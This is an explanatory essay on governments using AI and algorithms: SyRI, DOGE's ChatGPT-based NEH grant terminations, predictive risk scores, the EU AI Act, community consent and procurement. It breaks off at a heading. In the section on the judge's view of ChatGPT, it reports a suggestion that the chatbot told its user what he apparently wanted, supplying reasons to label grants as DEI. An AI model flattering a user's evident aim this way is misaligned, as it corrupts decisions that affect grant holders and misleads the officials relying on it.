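A group of civil society organisations sued. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) decided the case under Article 8 of that convention, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life for a legitimate aim if the interference is proportionate. The judges accepted the government's aim, agreeing that fraud cost the public hundreds of millions of euros and that fighting it met a pressing social need. They also rejected the argument that SyRI had to be proved effective in advance.

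The government lost on proportionality, largely because of its secrecy. It refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators, even to the court, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the judges that SyRI used a "simple decision tree" and that inspectors had validated it, but the judges could check neither claim. They also could not tell whether the model linked poverty or an immigrant background to fraud, a real danger because the government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas. Human analysts screened out false positives, but their final selection was also secret, so the court gave that safeguard little weight.

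The amount of data also counted against the government. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. Each participating body decided for itself whether its files were necessary, and no independent body looked at the combined files before a project began.

The judgment is narrower than some accounts suggest. The court did not outlaw risk profiles, and it distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which officials had matched small sets of data using objective criteria. It refused to order the government to publish the model or destroy the data. It also left open the possibility of a revised system, because it objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate" for it.

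The Dutch government chose to hide a points system that it could have printed on a few pages. An agency using a frontier model cannot fully explain how the model reaches an answer, even if the agency wants to. Under the Hague court's reasoning, it would need to compensate by publishing the standing instructions, limiting which records go in, getting an independent review beforehand and notifying the people affected.

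### The humanities grants

The third case centres on a general-purpose model. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums. In early April 2025 its grant holders received notices ending more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh had chosen which grants to end. Both were employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up that January to cut spending, and neither had worked in government or grant-making before.

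The federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, reconstructed how they did it:

1. The NEH's own staff rated recent grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that presidential orders had told agencies to stop funding. The ratings were low, medium, high or not applicable.
2. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants".
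3. To find more grants to end among those that staff had rated not applicable, Fox gave their short descriptions to ChatGPT. Each time he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. He did not define DEI.
4. Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to make the final lists. Neither man read the grant applications.
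5. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked them to spare some projects. They refused, and Fox sent the termination notices with McDonald's name at the bottom.

ChatGPT classified a grant for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome as related to DEI. It did the same for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for digitising old Boston Pops concert broadcasts, on the ground that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended solely because it had linked them to DEI.

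On 7 May 2026 the judge ruled against the government on three grounds. First, the DOGE employees had no legal authority to make the decisions, because Congress had given power over these grants to the NEH's chairperson and none to DOGE. Second, DOGE had violated free speech by withdrawing money from private scholars over the views it thought their work expressed. Third, it had violated equal protection. The judge wrote that DOGE "blatantly used protected characteristics as criteria for grant termination", including race, sex and religion (quoted in ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*, 2026). Fox had testified, for instance, that a film about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust was related to DEI because it amplified the voices of women in that culture.

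The judge ordered the government to withdraw the terminations but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### What the judge said about ChatGPT

All three grounds concern the officials. The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT rather than from them. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". The government could not identify a single case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and let a grant continue.

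The result would have been the same if Fox had gone through the list by hand. Perfect sorting by ChatGPT would not have changed it either, since McMahon held that it made no difference whether the labels were coherent. A better model would have spared the Boston Pops, but it would still have selected grants on an unlawful basis.

The judge suggested in passing that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated questions that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. That is plausible, because language models tend to give answers that fit what a user seems to want. But nobody had tested it for the court, and no part of the ruling depends on it.

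The judge did not decide the question that matters most to an overseer of frontier models, which is whether an agency acts rationally when it asks a chatbot about a one-paragraph summary and acts on a one-sentence reply. The natural place to decide it was the plaintiffs' additional claim that the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to give reasoned explanations. She did not rule on that claim because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. Citing this case as a ruling against the use of AI in government decisions overreads it.

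But it is a good example of what legal powers can uncover. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more, including the spreadsheet with ChatGPT's answers. McDonald, whose name was on the notices, had not known that anyone used ChatGPT. If Fox had typed his question into a chatbot and kept no copy, the court might never have seen it.

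### Checking an agency's authority

The three cases failed at different points, and an overseer can check each of them before an agency starts using a model. For the invented county and its family histories, the questions would be:

- Who does the law say must decide? If it names a supervisor, the county should show that supervisors have the time and information to disagree with the history. McDonald's signature did not make the decisions his.
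- What facts does the law tell that person to consider? The overseer should compare them with the standing instructions, line by line. An instruction to open with any criminal history may give weight to something that the law treats as marginal, much as averaging replaced the income that Australian law required.
- May the county combine these records for this purpose? A parent's drug treatment file may be lawful to hold and unlawful to send to a call screener, or to a vendor.
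- Do the instructions mention race, sex, religion or disability, or words that stand in for them? Fox's keyword list would have failed this check in a minute.

The county's lawyers should state in writing whether a model may do the task before the county signs a contract. Robodebt's officials had legal advice and ignored it, so the overseer should read the advice itself, not just a statement that it exists.

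### Whether the output measures what the decision needs

A lawful tool can still answer the wrong question. The best-known case against a large family of such tools is *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan. They use the term predictive optimisation for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is one of their eight case studies. They raise seven objections, and argue that developers cannot easily design them away:

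- A good prediction does not always lead to a good decision.
- The target may differ from what the agency cares about, as a court-ordered removal differs from harm to a child.
- The people scored may differ from the people in the training data. Allegheny's developers trained their model on children whom the county had investigated, but it scores children whom the county has not yet decided to investigate.
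- Some futures are hard to predict from any data.
- A model may be less accurate for some groups than for others.
- People have little chance to contest a forecast of something they have not done.
- Once a score matters, people change their behaviour to suit it.

The first objection is the least obvious, and an example helps. Imagine 100 families with a high score. Without a visit from an investigator, a court will remove children from 50 of them, and a visit changes nothing, because the problems are beyond anything the investigator can offer. Another 100 families have a lower score. A court will remove children from 15 of these, but a visit that leads to childcare and help with the rent would cut that to 5. A county that sends its investigators to the high scorers prevents no removals, while one that sends them to the lower scorers prevents 10. The score could be perfectly accurate and still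 send help to the wrong homes. (Investigators also visit to protect children in immediate danger, and for that purpose the high scorers may be the right choice. The county has to know which purpose it has in mind.)

Good evidence supports the objection about predictability. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about children in several thousand American families and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs. Still, ranking people is easier than predicting exactly what will happen to them. Allegheny's score ranks children much better than chance, though it puts about one pair in four in the wrong order.

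Defenders of risk scores reply that officials make predictions too. A call screener who closes a referral is predicting that the child will be safe, often after reading only part of the file, and another screener might decide differently. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with a model's. In their simulation, the model could have cut the number of people jailed by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime by those released. In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps narrowed after the county adopted its score. On this view, an overseer who rejects a tool for being inconsistent or biased has to show that the staff it would assist do better.

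The defenders are right that a tool should be compared with current practice, which critics of risk scores sometimes leave out, but there are other alternatives too. The invented county could spend the price of a tool on more screeners, a short checklist or help for families that doesn't require ranking them. Officials' errors and a formula's errors also differ in how easy they are to stop. Officials share prejudices, so their mistakes are not random, but a flawed formula repeats the same mistake in every case it touches, as fast as Robodebt sent out bills. Wang and colleagues argue that those who want to deploy a tool should carry the burden of proof. That seems fair, since the agency and its vendor have data that the people being scored lack.

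The overseer should ask the agency for three figures before it buys the tool: how often current staff get these decisions wrong, how often the tool gets the same cases wrong, and what the same money would achieve elsewhere. An agency that has never measured its own error rate cannot claim that a model will improve on it.

Much of this argument is about forecasts, and many uses of frontier models don't involve forecasting. A summary of a family's past isn't a prediction unless the model adds that the pattern "suggests escalating risk", which the county's standing instructions should forbid. But if a supervisor asks the same model to rank the day's referrals, the model is forecasting, and the seven objections apply again.

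The objection about targets applies to frontier models even when they predict nothing, because two words in the instructions may be enough to make a model look for the wrong thing. DOGE wanted to find grants that promoted DEI, but it asked the model whether each description related "at all" to DEI. That is a much looser test, which almost any humanities project can be made to pass. McDonald was shown some of the results under oath and said he saw no DEI in them.

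### How the EU sorts public uses of AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, answers part of the question in advance by sorting AI systems according to their use. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the deadlines through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). These are the categories and dates that now matter to public bodies:

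| Category | Public-sector examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment; predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone | 2 February 2025; two further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk by use (the Act's Annex III) | Deciding who gets, loses or must repay essential benefits; many uses in policing, asylum, courts, education and hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
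| High-risk as part of a regulated product (Annex I) | AI inside a medical device at a public hospital | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Other | A chatbot that answers residents' questions; drafting internal memos | 2 August 2026 for telling people that they are dealing with an AI; otherwise few duties |

The amendment did not change the start date of the disclosure duty for chatbots, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Companies that make general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025.

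High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, logging, accuracy and human oversight. Public bodies have an additional task under Article 27. Before first using most systems in the Annex III category, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment has to describe:

- how the body will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
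- what specific harm it could do to them
- who will oversee it
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The body must send the result to the national regulator. This duty follows the Annex III timetable, so it now also starts on 2 December 2027. Agent Liability EU (2026) gave this as the expected date before the amendment passed.

The assessment would prompt some of the right questions, but it does not directly address whether the agency has legal authority or whether the output measures what the agency needs to know to make the decision. A body may also reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case. The Dutch government did something similar with SyRI, relying on a single data protection assessment made when the law was drafted, and the Hague judges were not satisfied this was enough for later projects.

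The categories also cover less than their names suggest. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's division by 26. The Annex III list omits scholarly grants and does not name child protection screening. An agency can also argue that a system in a listed field is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human decision, much as American agencies argue that a summary is not "a principal basis" for one. The European exception has a firmer limit, since a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Regulators and courts will have to settle whether a one-page history of a family counts as profiling.

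The Act does address one problem specific to general-purpose models, which is that an agency may buy a model for ordinary office work and then use it for a high-risk purpose. The law can then treat the agency as the system's provider, with all the duties of a company that built it. In the EU, a benefits manager who asked an office chatbot to rank claimants for removal from a programme could make the whole agency subject to those duties.

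As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities more time, until 2 August 2030, to make the high-risk systems they already used comply, unless they changed the design significantly in the meantime. An overseer in the EU can challenge a system before any of these dates because the human rights convention and data protection law already apply. The Hague court relied on the convention alone when it struck down the SyRI legislation in 2020.

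## Seeking the consent of the people affected

An agency can have clear legal authority for a tool without ever having asked the people whose records the tool reads. Agencies that face this complaint usually reply that they engaged the community, which can mean almost anything. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked citizen participation on a "ladder", according to how much power officials actually gave up. Four levels are enough for an overseer. In the invented county, with its AI-written family histories, they would look like this:

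- Being told. The county announces that a model will summarise families' records.
- Being consulted. The county asks parents and screeners what they think, then decides for itself.
- Helping to design. Parents and screeners help write the standing instructions, for instance by settling whether a history should mention a mother's own childhood in care.
- Being able to refuse. A parent can keep the model away from the family's file, or a body that represents parents can stop the county using it at all.

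Only the last of these four is consent. An agency can truthfully report years of engagement after doing only the other three, so an overseer should ask who could have refused.

### Allegheny County's meetings and ethics review

Allegheny County held six meetings about its screening tool. Its Department of Human Services reports that three early meetings gathered feedback from outside organisations and funders. The three later meetings were open to the community, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. The county consulted participants but kept the decision for itself.

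Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation commissioned by the county, found that outsiders liked the presentations. The evaluators interviewed only a dozen people after the launch, half of whom worked in the county's child welfare office. The outsiders came from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court, and the evaluation does not mention interviewing parents. Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reported that, according to a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents, many people did not know the county used the tool.

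The county also commissioned an ethics review. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) accepted that meaningful consent was difficult and perhaps impossible to get, because agencies collect data for one purpose and use it for another, and people who need a service can't really refuse to provide their details. They thought the county could go ahead anyway, because someone had already called with a concern about a child, which gave it some reason to look. They also argued that if screeners were already entitled to read these records, the tool was just a better way of doing something permitted, though they noted that the strength of this argument depended on whether a diligent screener could have found the same information.

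The county left out most of these qualifications in its answer. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) lists consent among topics "not considered to be areas of concern", on the grounds that the county already held the data and the same staff would see the results. That establishes a right of access, but it doesn't settle whether parents who sought drug treatment would have agreed to let that treatment count towards a score.

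NCCPR, an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals of children, disputes that the review was independent. Tim Dare, one of the two reviewers, had co-written a 2012 report on the tool's New Zealand forerunner with several of its designers. An overseer should want a connection like that declared, though it doesn't make Dare's arguments wrong. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that technical design choices work as policy decisions. For example, showing screeners only the highest score in a household makes every child in it seem as much at risk as the highest-scoring one. The public could have debated that choice without knowing any statistics.

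The county went further with a later programme, Hello Baby, which offers voluntary support to parents of newborns and uses another model to find families with complex needs. From 2017 the county met civil rights groups and families who had used prevention services, especially fathers. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) reports that these meetings shaped how staff approach families and how much information service providers receive.

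Pittsburgh Magazine's *A Helping Hand for New Parents in Allegheny County* explains that parents can also opt out of the scoring. Of the risk scores described here, this is the only one that an individual family could clearly refuse. But the county scores families by default, so an overseer would need to know how many parents opted out and how many knew they could. If few opted out, it might be because parents approve of the scoring or because they missed a paragraph about it in a hospital leaflet.

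### Refusals by officials

Hello Baby scores children at birth, a practice a New Zealand minister had refused to allow. The country's Ministry of Social Development had planned to score about 60,000 newborns and check two years later how many of the high scorers had come to the authorities' attention. The ministry prepared carefully. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, count three ethics reviews and three further reviews of the main ethics review. But most of this work took place inside government. The study would have used families' data without their consent, and the ministry asked the ethics committee to hear its application in secret, according to McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*.

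In November 2014 the new minister, Anne Tolley, received a briefing paper on the study and had only to note the study's progress. Instead, she wrote on the paper "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" and stopped the work. She believed that officials meant to withhold help from high-scoring children to see whether the predictions came true. The ministry had not intended that. Dare, who had reviewed the ethics of this project too, insisted that the children would have received exactly the same services as they would have without the study.

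The public found out in July 2015, eight months after the decision, so the families had no chance to agree to the study or refuse it. An elected politician refused on their behalf, partly because she had misread the plan. She also had sounder doubts. She wondered what an official would say at the door of a family that had done nothing wrong, and she did not think the public had accepted the idea. Brendan Boyle, the ministry's chief executive at the time, later concluded that an agency should consult early but needs a proposal developed enough to consult people about.

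American officials have also withdrawn scores, for reasons that are less clear. Oregon's child welfare agency told staff in May 2022 that its hotline would stop using a score modelled on Allegheny's. The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press reported racial disparities in the Allegheny tool, and after Ron Wyden, one of Oregon's senators, had questioned the agency. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that Wyden welcomed the decision as a response to those concerns. The agency denied any connection with the press coverage. Its spokesman told Willamette Week that the score could not be combined with a new screening checklist (*Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse*, 2022).

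Both accounts may be partly true, since the agency also described the change as a step towards racial equity. A state spokesman told the Associated Press that California spent $195,273 exploring a similar model and stopped after examining how it might affect racial equity. Families had no vote in either state, although their advocates had helped make the subject uncomfortable for officials.

The case of St. Paul, Minnesota, is closer to a refusal by the people affected. Parents and teachers there organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it. They had no formal veto and won through political pressure. An overseer can't count on poorer or more frightened groups being able to apply the same pressure.

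### Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients

Amsterdam had a formal body for this purpose, the Participation Council. Its 15 members include benefit recipients and advocates, and they represent the people on welfare in the city, about 35,000 at the end of 2024. City staff presented the planned fraud model to the council in autumn 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), members' objections over the next six months led the city to use fewer variables and to drop some that might introduce bias, such as age. On the four-level scale, this counts as helping to design the model.

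It still didn't want the model, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city carried on. Amsterdam's elected council had even less say, because its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. The city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot that November, after it showed that the model was biased and no better than caseworkers.

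Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would have supported the model. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may have been right about their answer. But if the city had decided to go ahead whatever they thought, it was consulting them only about details, and it should have told them so at the first meeting.

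The pilot's failure doesn't prove the council right on every point, because even a perfect model would have screened every applicant. Recipients still didn't get a fair process when the city stopped the model, because it went back to decisions by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The model had also wrongly flagged these groups more often in the pilot. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, replied that the council had always said the old process was discriminatory too. Nobody had asked the council to choose between the two processes or offered it an alternative to both.

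### What parents and caseworkers ask for

For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran seven online workshops to ask whether agencies should use predictive models at all. The 35 participants were mostly parents whom child protection services had investigated and people who worked in the system. The team worked independently, whereas earlier researchers had worked with an agency and asked about particular design choices.

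Most participants opposed them. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Their suggestions fall into three groups:

- Don't build the tool. Spend the money on families directly, on smaller caseloads, or on better training and pay for caseworkers.
- Point the data at the agency. One participant argued that six past cases on a family's file show six occasions when the system failed to help. Others wanted software that would advise teachers and doctors when not to report a family.
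- If agencies insist on using models, restrict them. Participants wanted firm limits on reusing data and tools for new purposes, regular checks for racial bias, no postcodes, and more control for the families affected.

Views varied within each group. Some participants thought a model could reduce caseworkers' prejudice while larger reforms were under way, or could help direct services to families who needed them. Others feared that even an offer of help would bring more surveillance. Several distrusted the checklists that agencies use instead of models, because workers adjust their answers to get the result they want. Oregon had replaced its score with such a checklist.

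The numbers are weak evidence about parents in general, because the team recruited through personal contacts and an organisation for parents who had been through the system, and so probably reached people with strong views. The sample included few former foster children and nobody under 18. The workshops are better evidence of what people ask for when they can say no, and here the caseworkers often agreed with the parents. Stapleton and colleagues also acknowledge that, because they worked independently, no agency had any reason to act on what they heard.

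### When a council must vote first

About two dozen US cities and counties give elected officials a say before an agency buys surveillance technology. Many of their laws follow the ACLU's model bill, Community Control Over Police Surveillance. The police, and in some places any city department, must publish what the technology does and the rules for its use, hold a public hearing and win a council vote. Stapleton and colleagues suggest the same approach for predictive models in child welfare.

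San Diego shows that the outcome of public consultation depends heavily on who has the final vote. In 2023 its Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of residents and specialists, recommended that the city council reject a police plan for cameras and number-plate readers on streetlights, but the council approved it. In San Francisco, voters themselves loosened the law in March 2024 by passing a ballot measure that lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before bringing a policy to the city's elected board.

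There is no reliable national count of how often councils refuse proposals. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because a council that approves everything may not be scrutinizing proposals, or the police may have dropped their weakest ones once they knew they would have to defend them in public. An overseer can learn more from local minutes by looking for proposals that a department withdrew, delayed or narrowed before the vote. These laws reliably produce a published document and a deadline for objectors to act, both of which Amsterdam's elected members lacked.

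### Who speaks for the community?

Defenders of risk scores have a serious objection to seeking consent. The people who come to a meeting may not represent the people affected, and some of those with the most at stake, such as abused children, can't come. A council of benefit recipients represents neither the taxpayers who fund the benefits nor the applicants who wait longer because staff are chasing false leads. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the design of both the New Zealand and Allegheny models, made the point about children when New Zealand limited its plans to cases that someone had already reported. In AUT's *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool*, she treats that limit as a refusal of protection that the model could have offered. An agency also couldn't investigate fraud if it needed the suspect's permission.

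This is a good argument against giving any one group an absolute veto. It is a weaker argument for leaving the decision with the agency, which has no special claim to speak for children either and has budgets and a reputation to protect. The agency also has to show that children would benefit, and people may refuse because they doubt it. Nevil Pierse, one of New Zealand's own expert reviewers, thought slightly better prediction would do little good without more help for families. Adults who grew up in foster care can speak from experience about what children need, and agencies could deliberately recruit them.

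A sensible middle course is to let affected people delay a tool and force a public vote on it. If Amsterdam's Participation Council had held that power, its letter of March 2022 would have gone to the elected council a year before the pilot. Councillors might still have approved the model, but they could first have weighed the recipients' objection against taxpayers' interests, and then answered to voters for the result.

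### Consent when the uses keep changing

The Participation Council knew whom it represented and which model it was judging. An agency that buys a frontier model may use it first on benefit claimants and, within months, on parents, tenants and its own staff. Consent to the purchase can't cover all of these uses, so ways of seeking consent that work for a single risk score have to change.

Asking each person for consent works for some uses. Family services staff in Fairfax County, Virginia, get a client's consent before using AI to write up notes. They can ask at a natural moment and write the notes themselves if the client declines. Asking works badly for the invented county's histories, because a parent under suspicion may fear that refusing looks like hiding something. American federal policy has also moved away from individual refusal. The March 2024 White House memo told agencies to consult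 affected communities and, for AI that affects people's rights, to offer an opt-out where practicable. Its April 2025 replacement kept a duty to seek feedback but dropped the opt-out.

A standing panel can consider new uses as they arise if it hears about them. West Midlands Police in England has had an ethics committee advising on its data projects since 2019. In January 2026 its chief constable told MPs that Microsoft Copilot had produced a fictitious football match, which then appeared in police intelligence about visiting fans. A committee cannot review a use that begins when one officer types a question. A panel for the invented county would need the inventory, with every change to the standing instructions, and the right to call for a vote. It should also pay its members, since parents who have been through the system have jobs and need to arrange childcare.

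Indigenous data governance focuses on the data, which suits a general-purpose model better. Under the First Nations OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), a community has authority over information about its members, whatever software processes it. Māori organisations in New Zealand have developed a similar model for government data. An agency that followed such principles would have to go back to the community before sending its records to a new model or using them for a new purpose. The approach depends on a recognised collective with its own institutions, which most parents in an American county don't have. There is also little published evidence of how often these principles have changed or stopped a government's use of a language model.

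Of the ways to seek consent, public comment reaches the most people but gives each of them the least influence. In October 2025 the Canadian government ran a 30-day consultation on its national AI strategy, which drew more than 11,000 responses, and it used language models to help sort them. Critics who thought a month was too short organised a "People's Consultation on AI" in early 2026. Because the government's consultation was about national strategy, a person worried about an AI summary of their immigration file had no specific use of AI to object to. In 2025 California's court system took comments on a narrower subject, a draft rule for generative AI in court work. It then required every court that allows the technology to adopt a policy covering matters such as confidentiality and checking for errors. People could comment on the conditions for using AI, but they could not use the consultation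 to keep it out of their own cases.

No study has compared these approaches on the outcome that matters most, whether people receive better decisions, so the choice rests on judgement. For the invented county, the most workable arrangement is probably to ask for public comment on general limits, then require a panel to review any new use that involves an identifiable family before it starts. The panel could send a disputed use to the elected council, and the use would wait until the council had voted. Minor edits to the wording could go ahead, with notice to the panel.

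Frontier models make one part of seeking consent easier. New Zealand's officials struggled to consult people about a model that was still only a plan. In an afternoon, the invented county could write two versions of a fictional family's history, one that opens with a father's old conviction and one that opens with the grandmother who looks after the children. Parents and screeners could read both and object to particular sentences before the model was used on any real file.

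## Buying the model: contracts, disclosure and vendor power

Limits that parents or a council have agreed on bind a vendor only if the agency puts them in the contract. The contract also determines who may test the model, who keeps the logs and what happens when the vendor changes versions of the model. An agency can negotiate these terms most easily before it signs, but agencies start using many AI tools without any negotiation.

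### Routes into an agency

In a competitive tender, an agency publishes what it needs, vendors bid, officials compare the bids and lawyers check the contract. Most rules about buying AI assume this route. The others involve fewer checks:

- Small purchases. Below a set price, staff can buy with little paperwork, sometimes on a government payment card.
- Additions to existing software. A vendor adds an AI feature to a product the agency already uses, and it arrives with an update.
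- Free trials and nominal prices. The agency spends almost nothing, so nobody has to approve the spending.
- In-house tools. Staff build the tool themselves, which leaves no purchase to review.

*AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) draws on conversations with officials who had seen AI procurement rules at work in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. One city hired a vendor to film parking and analyse the footage with AI in a neighbourhood with a history of heavy policing. The study covered a single square, so it cost too little to trigger the full procurement process. Elsewhere, an agency bought a case management system for welfare claims as ordinary software. The system used AI to decide the order in which claims reached caseworkers, but nobody had expected it to include AI when the purchase began, so the extra checks for AI never applied.

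For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities. The employees described cities acquiring AI through small purchases, free trials and existing contracts, outside the usual tender. Nineteen interviews can't show what share of tools escapes review, and a city's own count would probably leave out tools it missed when they arrived.

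A supervisor could use an inexpensive chatbot subscription to rank every referral in the county, so a tool's price is a poor guide to its effect. Zick and colleagues argue that every AI tool should go through at least a brief check, whatever it costs and whoever built it. They also admit that the expert units they heard about handled only a few systems a year and could not keep up with many more. A county could manage the load by checking only tools that will process an identifiable person's case and buying the rest under normal purchasing rules.

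### What vendors disclose on a government form

Agencies that do review a tool often start by sending the vendor questions. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 US public bodies, publishes a standard form with 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, data, performance and risks. For *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people who work for vendors and ten who work for public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms on a published three-point scale, whose lowest score meant little or no relevant information.

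Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score and 10 got the middle score. One vendor had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what they showed. Even the answers with the middle score rarely identified whose records the vendor had used or how it got them.

Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. (The paper also gives a count of 22 forms with the lowest score for evaluation.) Other forms gave a figure that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the invented county got that answer from the vendor of its history-writing tool, it would not know whether a history counted as accurate if it left out a grandmother who had looked after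 the children. Some vendors answered the performance question with the working time their product saved, which is useful to a manager but doesn't measure errors.

The interviews explain much of this. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. Vendors also expect competitors to use freedom-of-information laws to read anything they send to a government. Some can't answer even if they want to, because a firm that builds its product on another company's general-purpose model usually has no access to that model's training data. Agencies that buy products built on frontier models will normally face this problem.

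Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that disclosure forms cannot replace testing. A completed form looks transparent, but the agency cannot verify the answers, and its staff may lack the expertise to interpret them. They recommend that agencies use the form to start a conversation with the vendor, then rely on independent audits, trials in a controlled setting and their own tests.

Zick and colleagues asked a Harvard research group to find ways of complying with a procurement checklist while defeating its purpose. Suppose a vendor reports that its risk score is wrong for 10 percent of Black people and 10 percent of white people. The tool still discriminates if the errors for Black people are mostly false alarms and those for white people are mostly missed risks, but a procurement officer might take the matching figures as proof of fairness.

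The study measured what vendors wrote on the forms, so a product with a poor form might still work well. None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 staff. The largest AI companies publish much longer documents about their models, including test results. But those results concern the model in general, and the county would still have to find out how well it summarises the county's own files.

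### Paying a vendor for refusals

A vendor's payment terms may affect people more than anything it writes on a form. The clearest current example is WISeR, a programme in Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorisation, which means approval before a doctor treats a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began requiring a review of more than a dozen procedures in six states under WISeR. Doctors can seek approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Six private companies, one per state, do the reviews with the help of AI.

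The companies earn money when they refuse a request and nothing when they approve one. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a refusal starts with the average cost of the procedure in the region. CMS applies a discount and a payment rate, then adjusts the result for the company's quality score, which reflects accuracy and speed. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes that the contractors that normally review Medicare claims are instead paid for the cost of their reviews.

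The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records in March 2026, puts the companies' share of the savings at up to 20 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. At 20 percent, and ignoring the discount, a company would earn $1,200 for refusing a $6,000 procedure. Records EFF obtained show that low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 percent, so a company with poor scores would still earn at least $1,080.

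CMS replies that the design discourages wrongful refusals in other ways:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- A company loses its payment if a doctor or patient gets the refusal overturned.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each new review but is paid only once per patient for a given procedure.
- CMS audits decisions and can withhold money or remove a company from the programme.

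CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the programme leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and aims for automatic approvals wherever possible. CMS is also right that some doctors make money from procedures their patients don't need. Reviewers who are paid only for their costs have little reason to catch those procedures.

But the company can lose its payment only if someone appeals. If a patient gives up and lives with the pain, the refusal stands and the company can keep its fee. CMS could avoid this by paying the same amount whether a review ends in approval or refusal, and deducting money for wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals.

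### What the WISeR records show

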